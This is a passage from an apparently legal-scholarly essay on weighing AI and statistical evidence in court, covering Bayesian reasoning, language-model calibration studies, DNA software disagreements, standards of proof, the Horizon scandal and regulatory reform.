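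Defence lawyers can also commit a fallacy, as Smith's lawyer might by arguing that the match is worthless because ten innocent people match too. The match raised the probability of Smith's guilt from about one in 1.25 million to about one in 14. If the police had already narrowed the case to twenty equally likely suspects and compared only their photographs, a match with the same ratio of 99,000 would make the probability of his guilt more than 99.9%.

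People still disagree about where a database search belongs in this calculation. At John Puckett's trial, which followed a DNA search of 338,000 profiles, the defence's expert Bicka Barlow proposed multiplying the match probability of one in 1.1 million by the size of the database, which gives about one in three. A 1996 report by the US National Research Council had recommended this correction. Critics reply that it weakens a match as the database grows. A single match in a database of everyone on earth would then count for almost nothing, even though it would practically settle who left the DNA. In Bayes' formula, the search slightly strengthens the likelihood ratio by ruling out everybody else in the database, but a match from a search is usually less convincing because the prior odds are so low.

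Courts have no agreed way to set prior odds, but sometimes they don't need one. In *State v. Boyd*, a 1983 paternity case in Minnesota, an expert testified that about one unrelated man in 1,121 would have the right genes to be the father. With that test result, a prior probability of only 1% that the defendant was the father rises to 92%. Any prior above about 0.8% leads to at least 90%, and the mother's testimony alone would justify a higher prior than that. For the face match, though, reasonable priors lead to anything from 7% to near certainty.

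### Calibration

A system's stated confidence is harder to interpret than a likelihood ratio because it may not match how often the system is right. If a system is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right.

Researchers measure how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy by asking it many questions with known answers and sorting the replies into bands by stated confidence. In each band they compare the average stated confidence with the share of answers that were right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band, so zero means the two figures matched in every band.

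A test from the second half of 2026 shows how the calculation works. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state its chance of solving each one. The model then tried to solve them. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained.

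| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 47.7 points |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 56.8 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 54.8 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 45.0 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) | 90.0 points |

The weighted average of the gaps is 51.3 points, or an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of solving a problem, but it solved 10.3% of them. It made these forecasts before attempting extremely hard mathematics problems, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for a question about a robbery. The forecasts were still somewhat informative. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time.

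A system can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also true. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to believe. For example, if 95% of defendants in a court were guilty, a program that printed "guilty, 95%" for every file without reading it would be perfectly calibrated.

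If a court hears only that a system has a low calibration error, it should also ask how often the system gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

### How well language models know what they know

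Most recent measurements show that language models are overconfident, by an amount that varies greatly with the task. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues gave six sets of questions to eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

For one set of questions, the researchers could control the difficulty exactly. Each model received a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which that person would die, and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. American life tables supplied the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, but the true chance averaged 9.6%. On the easier versions, which allowed a wider margin, the models were underconfident. People show the same pattern.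 Michael and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that harder questions lower accuracy more than confidence, since confidence follows accuracy only loosely. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this set, with an expected calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and the newer models did fairly well. Expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, ranged from 0.067 for a version of GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that was among the newest tested. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.053. Five of the fifteen models had a worse Brier score than someone who guesses at random and always states a 25% chance of being right.

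Some of the questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models gave a confidence of about 25% on these and were right more often than that. So a good model can recognise an obviously unanswerable question. A question about who robbed a shop looks answerable from the case file, but the file may not contain the answer.

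Calibration on one kind of question is poor evidence of calibration on another. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models and found that the large ones had an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero on multiple-choice medical questions. On short factual questions with no options to choose from, every model had an ECE between 49.0% and 84.2%. An expert who cited the medical figure to support a model's confidence on short factual questions would badly mislead the court.

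Calibration is worst on the most difficult questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the company Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety. As of August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) leaderboard answered 25% correctly with a calibration error of 50 points, and the other models' errors ranged from 34 to 89 points. These errors were calculated with a slightly different formula, which gives large gaps more weight. Models have improved a great deal since then, but GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts suggest that the problem returns with the next set of questions that are too hard.

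*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a forensic task, judging the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence either did not help predict whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a high figure was more informative about which model had produced it than about the text.

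An expert can check a model's probabilities for consistency without knowing the right answer. If exactly one of four suspects did it, the four probabilities have to add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated each of four competing answers to a question. The ratings added up to roughly 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. An expert could ask a chatbot separately about Smith and each of the other suspects, and a total of 250% would be enough to discredit the 95% for Smith.

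The models may contain better information about their accuracy than the poor figures suggest. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal numbers contain a fairly well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, and that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence the model writes down. Reading the signal requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the leading chatbots do not give to litigants.

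Outsiders can still correct the stated figures. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model was right at each level of stated confidence on one set of questions, then replaced its stated confidence with that success rate on new questions. In court, an expert could report, for example, that this model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 95% on files like Smith's. But it is difficult to find enough files like Smith's. In the table above, the model solved three of the eight problems it had rated between 80% and 89%. With so few problems, the real success rate at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 69%.

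### One DNA sample, two likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios can vary widely between programs, although they can look like a safer kind of number because they come from an explicit statistical model. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal drug case in which two programs analysed the same trace of DNA from a drug package. Both results favoured the defendant, who denied possession. With STRmix, the data were 24 times as probable if he had not contributed to the sample as if he had. With TrueAllele, they were between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times as probable, depending on the population used for comparison.

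Both programs' results weighed against the defendant's DNA being on the package, but the difference between them could still decide a case. Suppose other evidence had put the odds that his DNA was there at 1,000 to 1 in favor. STRmix's figure would reduce those odds to about 42 to 1, a probability of 98%. TrueAllele's lower figure would change them to 1,200 to 1 against.

Much of the difference came from the data that each program received. The laboratory's instrument draws a graph whose peaks represent genetic variants, and very small peaks may be real DNA or noise. The laboratory's rule was to ignore peaks below 40 units, which left STRmix with 24 peaks. TrueAllele, which models the noise, used 210. Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's creator, and two co-authors then ran STRmix at a range of thresholds. The ratio in favour of exclusion was 3.35 at a threshold of 90 and 30.5 million at a threshold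 of 20 (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2023, a commentary on Thompson's report). Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, also blamed differences in the programs' models and a special procedure that TrueAllele used at some points in the genome.

Scientists on the STRmix side answered Thompson in a letter, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). They reran their program at a threshold of 25 and got a likelihood ratio of about 125,000 favoring exclusion if two people had contributed to the sample, but only 20 if three had. They saw no sign of a third contributor.

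Thompson recommends that analysts repeat low-level analyses with different thresholds and report any large differences. The letter strongly opposes this, because a rerun cannot show which figure is right and an analyst could pick whichever one suits. It uses an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger: if two weather forecasters disagree, we learn only that forecasts can differ, but if one has been right on 90% of days and the other on 50%, we know which one to believe.

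The letter is right that only a track record can show which program to trust. Thompson wants that kind of evidence too, from tests on samples of known origin that closely resemble the one in the case. But the reruns show a court how much a figure like 24 depends on an earlier decision about small peaks. The analyst could report the standard result as the main one and the others beside it, which leaves little room for picking a favorable result.

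If a program's likelihood ratios are well calibrated, a ratio of 24 in favour of exclusion should occur 24 times as often in tests of people who did not contribute to a sample as in tests of people who did. Two programs that are both well calibrated on ordinary samples may still disagree on trace samples. *A tale of two PG systems* (2024) compared STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 mock mixtures. The programs reached the same conclusion in about 91% of 152 comparisons. They contradicted each other in two, and in the other twelve only one program's result was inconclusive. The disagreements usually involved small amounts of DNA, and the results were closer when STRmix used the lower threshold. A review, *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, reports that STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix generally give ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other.

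### Putting a number on the standard of proof

The civil standard translates easily into a probability of more than 50%. For proof beyond reasonable doubt, decision theory offers a way to derive a figure from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and let P be the probability of guilt. The expected harm is 10 × (1 − P) from convicting and P from acquitting, so convicting is better only when P is more than 10/11, or about 91%. If both mistakes are equally bad, as they arguably are in a civil case between companies, the same calculation gives 50%.

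Wu and colleagues use this arithmetic to score language models that can answer or abstain. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and the penalty for a wrong answer depends on how cautious the user wants to be. For a user who wants an answer only when it is more than 91% likely to be right, the penalty is ten points. A model that states 95% confidence when its real chance of being right is 70% will answer anyway and lose 2.3 points on average each time. A court that convicted on such a model's word would make the same mistake, because the real chance of guilt would be only 70%.

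The figure of 91% depends entirely on the ratio of ten, which comes from the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the calculation ignores the benefits of correct verdicts and implies that the threshold should be higher for murder than for petty theft, which is disputed. The threshold also does not guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If every defendant were 92% likely to be guilty, a court using it would convict them all and wrongly acquit no one.

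Judges willing to name a figure have come close to this one, though their answers vary. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), the federal judge Jack Weinstein reported asking his colleagues in Brooklyn, and those who gave a number put proof beyond a reasonable doubt between 76% and 95%. In C. M. A. McCauliff's larger survey of federal judges, published in 1982, the average was about 90%.

Courts nevertheless refuse to give jurors a number, and some refuse to give any definition. In 1988 a federal appeal court said that jurors already know what "reasonable" and "doubt" mean, and that attempts to define reasonable doubt only "muddy the water". Laurence Tribe feared in 1971 that formulas would make jurors see their task as mechanical. Courts probably also avoid a number because announcing a threshold of 91%, for example, would mean admitting that about one in eleven convicted defendants who only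 just met it was innocent.

English judges have objected to percentages even in civil cases. In a 2013 judgment, Lord Justice Toulson warned of "pseudo-mathematics" and held that nobody can properly speak of a 25% chance that something has happened, because either it has or it has not. This seems mistaken, at least if a probability expresses how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The person deciding does not know whether it happened, and the 25% describes how strongly the evidence they have suggests that it did.

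*Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019) defends the use of percentages. Mostyn, an English judge, had used them in *Re D* (2014), a case about whether a mother had deliberately turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen. A nurse might have been wrong that the supply was off, or a student nurse might have turned it off by accident. English law treats a fact that is more likely than not as certain. The local authority's lawyer asked Mostyn to decide first whether the supply had been off, and only then who had turned it off.

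For the sake of example, Mostyn put the chance that someone had turned the oxygen off at 55% and, if someone had, the chance that it was the mother at 40%. If the court treats the 55% as certainty, it will find the student nurse to blame, at 60%. If it keeps all three possibilities open, there is a 45% chance that nobody turned the oxygen off, a 33% chance that the student did and a 22% chance that the mother did, so nothing is proved against either of them.

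The same problem can arise with AI outputs in civil cases. Suppose a face match makes it 60% likely that the man at the till was Smith, and other evidence makes it 60% likely that the man at the till took the money. Each finding meets the civil standard of proof on its own, but if the two are independent, the chance that Smith took the money is only 36%.

### Whether 95% could be enough

In the most favourable case for the machine, a program reads the whole police file and puts the probability of Smith's guilt at 95%. In tests on thousands of earlier files, it was right 95% of the time when it gave that figure. This is above 91%, so the arithmetic seems to support a conviction.

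The program's probability does not account for the evidence heard at trial. Suppose it puts the probability that Smith is guilty at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. A witness then testifies that Smith was with her on the evening of the crime, and her testimony is ten times as probable if he is innocent as if he is guilty. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 66%. Someone has to decide how believable the witness is and adjust the probability accordingly.

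The figure also has a base rate built into it. If nine out of ten suspects in the earlier files were guilty, the program could have given Smith a 90% probability of guilt before reading his file. Raising that to 95% changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so the evidence in his file has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1. Jurors are supposed to presume a defendant innocent and not count the charge against him, but the program's figure depends heavily on it. If the police in another town charged people on weaker grounds, and only half of them were guilty, the same evidence should give a figure of 68%.

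Jurors who added the program's 95% to the other evidence would count the neighbour's statement twice, because the 95% already reflects it. They could instead start from the program's figure and adjust only for evidence the program had not seen, but they would need to know which documents it relied on and how much weight it gave each, and at present nobody can tell them.

Even if the program has seen everything, the 95% is an average, and like the 99% in the yellow light example, it may not hold for Smith's kind of case. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 files with that figure contained DNA evidence, and the program was right in 99% of them. The other 200 depended on a single eyewitness, and it was right in 79% of those. Overall, it was right in 95% of the files. If the case against Smith rests on one eyewitness, the right figure for him is 79%, which is not enough to convict.

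Probably no one could test such a program either, because a test requires case files in which the truth is known, and for most crimes the only record is the verdict or a guilty plea. A program that agrees with juries 95% of the time predicts juries well, but it would reproduce their mistakes, including those about eyewitnesses.

The last difficulty would remain even with perfect data. A threshold of 91% depends on a judgement about how bad it is to convict an innocent person, and accuracy does not give a program or its developer the authority to make that judgement. American law leaves it so firmly to the jury that a judge may not direct a conviction even when certain of the defendant's guilt. For this reason, as well as the general objections to bare statistics, a stated 95% should never be enough by itself for a criminal conviction.

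A model's number can sometimes be enough to settle a narrow question in a civil case. Suppose a courier company has to prove that a customer signed for a parcel, and a program puts the probability that the signature is genuine at 95%. The program has been tested on thousands of signatures whose authors are known, including a realistic share of forgeries. The customer has had the chance to test it too, and offers no evidence except a denial. A judge could reasonably find for the company, just as she could on the word of one handwriting expert, but she would still have to decide for herself that nothing about the case made the test results inapplicable.

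Criminal courts that have accepted a number as nearly sufficient had much stronger figures than 95%. In the Missouri DNA case, the figure was one in a quintillion. Even if the suspect had started out as one of eight billion equally likely people, a likelihood ratio of a quintillion would put the odds that he left the DNA at more than 100 million to one. A 95% probability means odds of only 19 to 1, so a conviction would depend much more on the other evidence.

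## Process evidence: judging the system instead of the witness

The judge in the courier case could rely on the signature program because people had tested it on thousands of signatures, even though no witness saw the customer sign. Cheng and Nunn (2019), in *Beyond the Witness*, argue that much modern evidence gets its value this way. They call it process-based evidence, meaning that its reliability depends on a standardized procedure and hardly at all on the individual who carried it out. They think American law handles such evidence badly because the rules developed when evidence came from people.

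If a chair made by a craftsman collapses, the court can usefully question him about his wood and joints. If the chair came off a production line, the worker who fitted its legs won't be able to tell the court anything about that particular chair, so the court needs the design, the quality checks and the record of defects.

A machine's involvement does not settle which kind of evidence a court has. A shop receipt is process evidence even though a clerk scans the items, because any other clerk would have produced the same receipt. If someone photographs a building over several months to show how it decayed, the accuracy of the pictures depends on the camera, but the dates depend only on the photographer's honesty.

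Cheng and Nunn's best example is a professional perfume tester who has to say whether two fragrances are the same. If he sniffs both and gives his opinion, he is an ordinary witness. If somebody else hands him coded samples, and he has a known success rate on earlier samples, his answer is process evidence, even if nobody can explain how he tells fragrances apart. An AI output can be either kind of evidence. A chatbot's answer to one improvised question from an officer is like the tester's opinion. An output that an expert gets with a fixed prompt and a fixed version of the model, with a measured success rate on similar files, is closer to process evidence.

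### What the court would examine

Bank tellers do not remember routine deposits, and laboratory technicians do not remember individual samples, so Cheng and Nunn see little use in calling them as witnesses. They would instead give the opposing party access to the process, including calibration results, operating procedures and performance reviews. That party could also test the process directly, for instance by sending in samples whose contents only it knows.

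In some cases, a judge could admit process evidence without such access. Cheng and Nunn suggest exceptions for machines that a government agency has certified, procedures that an independent body has accredited, and everyday devices such as phones and cameras. Another exception might cover machines that no longer exist, if the circumstances made their results trustworthy.

The jury would then consider how well people have tested the process, how open it is to outside criticism, and whether it follows objective standards, such as a threshold set in advance. No single factor is essential. A publicly used method counts as more open because many people have had the chance to find its faults, whereas a company may be the only one to have examined its private method.

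Cheng and Nunn would also change the confrontation right. When a laboratory's computer declares a DNA match by fixed thresholds, they regard the process as the accuser, so the defendant would get access to the laboratory instead of cross-examining a technician. An analyst who compares hairs under a microscope would still have to testify, because that result depends on the analyst's judgement. They considered this approach compatible with *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), where the Supreme Court upheld a conviction although nobody from the outside DNA laboratory had testified. *Smith v. Arizona* has since rejected the main reasoning behind that decision, so their reading has less support than it had in 2019.

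The approach is weakest on one-off mistakes. A laboratory with an excellent record may still have swapped two vials in the case at hand. Cheng and Nunn are probably right that the technician would not remember, but barcode scans, seal numbers and a second test of the stored sample might reveal the swap. The opponent therefore needs the record of the particular run as well as the laboratory's general record.

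### Business records and simple instruments

American courts already judge some evidence by the process that produced it. It would be absurd to call everyone who contributed to a bank statement to testify, so the hearsay exception for business records admits the statement on the reasoning that businesses routinely make such records, check them and depend on them. A custodian once had to describe the routine in court, but since 2000 federal courts have accepted a written certificate instead.

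Cheng and Nunn complain that the exception admits records without giving anyone a way to test them. They imagine a woman who says the defendant's conduct made her use extra electricity for three weeks and offers this year's and last year's bills as proof. The electricity company's certificate shows that both bills are routine records. It does not show whether the company changed its practices between the two bills, and such a change might account for the whole difference.

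The business records exception also depends on incentives. A bank has reason to record deposits accurately because its customers will complain about errors. Under *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a business generally cannot use the exception for records it made with a lawsuit in mind. A DNA calculation that a laboratory runs for the prosecution therefore fits the exception less well than a bank statement does, even if the laboratory runs hundreds of them in the same way.

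Scales and thermometers get even easier treatment. The August 2025 text of draft Rule 707 exempted "simple scientific instruments", and AAJ (2026), the American trial lawyers' association, objected that the exemption would do little to narrow the rule. Simplicity may be the wrong criterion. A phone's clock is far more complicated than a kitchen scale, but its owner would notice within a day or so if it were wrong, and anybody can compare it with another clock. Courts can reasonably accept an instrument when its errors are easy to notice and it is easy to check, which excludes a program whose wrong answers look just like its right ones, however familiar the program is.

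### The English presumption

English courts went further and presumed that mechanical instruments, such as speedometers and traffic lights, had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Parliament reversed this for computers in 1984 (Green, *Computer says guilty*, 2023). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required a party relying on a computer record to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly, and that any faults had not affected the output (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

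Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, said in a speech published on Parallel Parliament that the Post Office had been among those asking for the repeal, to make its prosecutions easier. The old presumption then applied to computers too. To rebut it, a defendant needs some evidence that the computer went wrong, and the prosecution usually holds that evidence.

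Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the presumption should cover only classes of device known to be trustworthy. Mechanical instruments are a bad comparison for software. Drivers notice when a traffic light sticks, but an accounting program can handle a million transactions correctly, mishandle one, and keep running with no sign of the error.

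### Horizon

From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Self-employed managers called sub-postmasters ran most of the branches and generally had to cover any shortfall. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions in England and Wales, often charged the sub-postmaster with theft or false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions.

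Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010. Infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* notes that her lawyers asked several times for more disclosure about the system. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while eight weeks pregnant.

In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu staff had also been able to alter branch balances. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. In a passage that Infolaw quotes, the Court of Appeal said that defendants had been "inevitably unable to discharge that improper burden" of proving Horizon wrong, and that each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable.

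That last point shows a risk in judging systems by their record. Horizon's record looked good partly because it consisted of verdicts that Horizon had produced. The usual argument for trusting business records is that a business, such as a bank, has a reason to find its errors. That argument failed too, because the Post Office could make the sub-postmasters cover the shortfalls that Horizon's errors created.

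People disagree about how much the presumption contributed. According to goActuary's *On Trusting Technology*, a forum post, nobody is known to have cited it in any case against a sub-postmaster. The government has blamed deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and DIGIT reports the government's view that no change to the presumption could protect a court from a party that misleads it. That is true, but the presumption lets a party say nothing about whether its system was working. A party that has to prove this must make specific claims, which the opponent can check and for which a lying witness risks prosecution.

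*Resolving disputes through computer evidence*, published by Bentham's Gaze, argues that reversing the burden would not be enough. Much of the cost of the 2019 trial came from forcing the Post Office to disclose documents about Horizon's bugs. Most computer systems today cannot produce good evidence that they were working correctly, so developers would have to design them to keep such evidence.

### The review since 2025

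In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption. One difficulty was scope, because a text message on a phone and a balance calculated by software are both computer evidence. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, proposed three tiers of scrutiny for different types of system, with the burden on the prosecution. *Post Office scandal*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, raises the problem of AI systems so complex that even their makers cannot explain a conclusion. If the presumption covered such systems, a defendant might have to prove a fault that no one could find.

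The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026, GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quoted the minister Lord Stockwood as saying that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". The same month, members of the House of Lords tried to restore section 69.

In March the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a looser version, published on Parallel Parliament. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Courts would not have needed a hearing over every text message. The weak point was unchallenged evidence, since a defendant who doesn't know about a bug has no reason to object. Baroness Kidron, who supported the change, asked how someone harmed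 by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system.

The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot gave the minister the benefit of the doubt but said that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place, as Parallel Parliament records. Lord Beamish added that the first case about Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran on floppy disks, was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. The Conservative Lord Keen complained, in a speech also on Parallel Parliament, that the government had had long enough.

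The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), did not amend the parts on disclosure, expert evidence or hearsay. As of 9 September 2026, the ministry's page still showed no outcome from the call for evidence.

### Testing before use

In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Andrea Roth lists ways for a legal system to guard against misleading evidence. It can exclude the evidence, require safeguards when people create it, let the parties attack it in court, or demand a high standard of proof. American law relies mainly on the last two. Roth wants more early safeguards for software, because one good test can protect many defendants.

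The Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine, is an example of software that was tested late. A software expert found 19,500 errors in its code and thought nine could affect a reading. The court still admitted the results, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that an error had changed the reading in the case, but it ordered changes to the program for the future. Earlier testing might have allowed the errors to be fixed before anybody was charged.

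Testing a system before use has limits. Roth points out that a DNA program's likelihood ratio, unlike a measured concentration, has no true value to compare it with. Calibration tests only partly solve this problem. A test before launch would not have been enough for Horizon either, because Fujitsu kept changing the program while the branches were using it. Courts would also need a log of known errors, kept up to date for as long as the system produces evidence.

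### Access and certification

Misra's lawyers needed access to the system more than any other safeguard, and nearly all the substitutes for cross-examination that Roth and Welton propose depend on it. The main objection is again cost, since it took a joint claim by 555 sub-postmasters to expose Horizon's faults. Cheng and Nunn recognise that opponents might damage a machine or learn trade secrets, and they expect judges to supervise inspections much as they supervise the questioning of witnesses.

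Independent certification would spread the cost of testing across many cases. A public laboratory could test a face recognition program once, under the conditions police usually encounter, and publish the results for every defendant to use. Britain already requires official approval for speed cameras and breath-testing machines before prosecutors can rely on them in the usual way.

A certificate has the same limits as any validation study. The certifier may also depend on the company for its information. Worst of all, judges may treat the certificate as conclusive, which would in effect bring back the English presumption. A sensible certificate would state the version and conditions it covers, and an opponent with a specific reason for doubt would still get access.

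### Corroboration

Some reformers would never allow a conviction on a machine's output alone. American law already limits convictions based only on a confession or an accomplice's word. Cheng and Nunn cite a proposal by Boaz Sangero and Mordechai Halpert that no single piece of evidence of any kind should be enough to convict. A rule like this guards against errors that nobody has thought of and that error rates therefore don't include.

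It can also give odd results. A DNA match with a likelihood ratio of a million would fail if it were the only evidence. A match with a ratio of 1,000 would pass if a shopkeeper's vague description doubled the odds, although the combined evidence would be 500 times weaker.

The Horizon cases show both the promise and the danger of requiring corroboration for machine evidence. The Court of Appeal paid particular attention to cases with no independent evidence that any money was missing, and a corroboration rule would have made prosecutors look for some. But some sub-postmasters had signed accounts that matched Horizon's figures so that they could keep trading, and then pleaded guilty to false accounting. Those admissions looked like independent support but resulted from the same faulty figures. Scots law requires corroboration, yet Scottish courts also convicted sub-postmasters. The rule is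 useful for machine evidence only if the supporting evidence would probably not exist if the machine were wrong.

### Courts without a jury

In Germany, professional judges, sometimes sitting with lay judges, decide both the law and the facts. They must investigate for themselves, weigh the evidence freely and give written reasons. Germany has no general hearsay rule like the American one, but a court that relies on what a witness saw must normally hear that witness in person. Swiss criminal courts also weigh evidence freely. Sabine Gless, whose comparison Roth cites, describes how differently the German and American systems approach machine evidence as a result.

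An American judge decides whether the jury may hear evidence of a face match, while a German judge is more likely to appoint an expert to examine the match and must then explain in the judgment why the result is convincing. The expert works for the court, so neither party picks one whose opinion suits it. But perhaps nobody in the courtroom will have both the skill and the motive to challenge the face-matching program, and a judge who does not understand it may just repeat the expert's report.

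For routine measurements, German courts already use a scheme much like Cheng and Nunn's. Since 1993 they have accepted speed readings from officially recognized, standardized procedures without a full technical inquiry, unless there are concrete signs of a mistake. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a fair trial can require the authorities to give a driver access to measurement data that are not in the case file. Drivers still have to find any error themselves, which can be impossible if the device did not store its raw measurements.

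In the March debate, Arbuthnot summarised a letter from Levitt that made a similar contrast with England. In Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols before a court relies on their output, and in France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered. Arbuthnot remarked that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some of these tools before they reach a court. Its high-risk category includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, certain tools for predicting reoffending, and tools that help judges interpret facts and law. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, make the system log its operation automatically, and allow for human oversight. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August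 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until December 2027 at the latest.

The Act does not require courts to exclude the output of a system that breaks these rules, so exclusion is still a matter of national law. The Act's main value in a trial may be the documents and logs it calls for, which most systems now lack.

Since 2 February 2025, it has been illegal to use an AI system to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts directly linked to a crime. This distinction is close to the one between bare statistics and individualized evidence.

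### A rival to expert opinion?

Cheng and Nunn acknowledge a "deep kinship" between their three factors and the *Daubert* factors. A face recognition program that did badly on one set of factors would be unlikely to do well on the other, so process evidence is not a separate theory of what makes an output reliable.

Under Rule 702, the judge keeps unreliable opinions from the jury, whereas Cheng and Nunn mainly offer their factors to help jurors decide how much weight to give process evidence. They hesitate to give judges a similar power to exclude it because there is so much process evidence that this would shift a good deal of authority away from juries. That seems right for a routine receipt. But jurors are no better at judging the process behind a DNA calculation or a face match than at judging an expert's method, so there is little reason to give up the judge's check, or the expert who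 explains whether the test results apply to the case.

The process view is most useful where the expert rules do not apply. A Horizon balance was a company's routine accounting figure, and an investigator could present it without giving an expert opinion. Draft Rule 707 might not have covered it either, because a prosecutor could have called it an ordinary business record. Cheng and Nunn's proposed right of access would have applied from the start.

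They also suggest, more tentatively, that courts should prefer processes to people and exclude a witness whose testimony merely overlaps with a video. Applied more widely, such a preference would have made the Horizon cases worse, because the evidence from people in those cases was the sub-postmasters' truthful statements that they had not taken the money.
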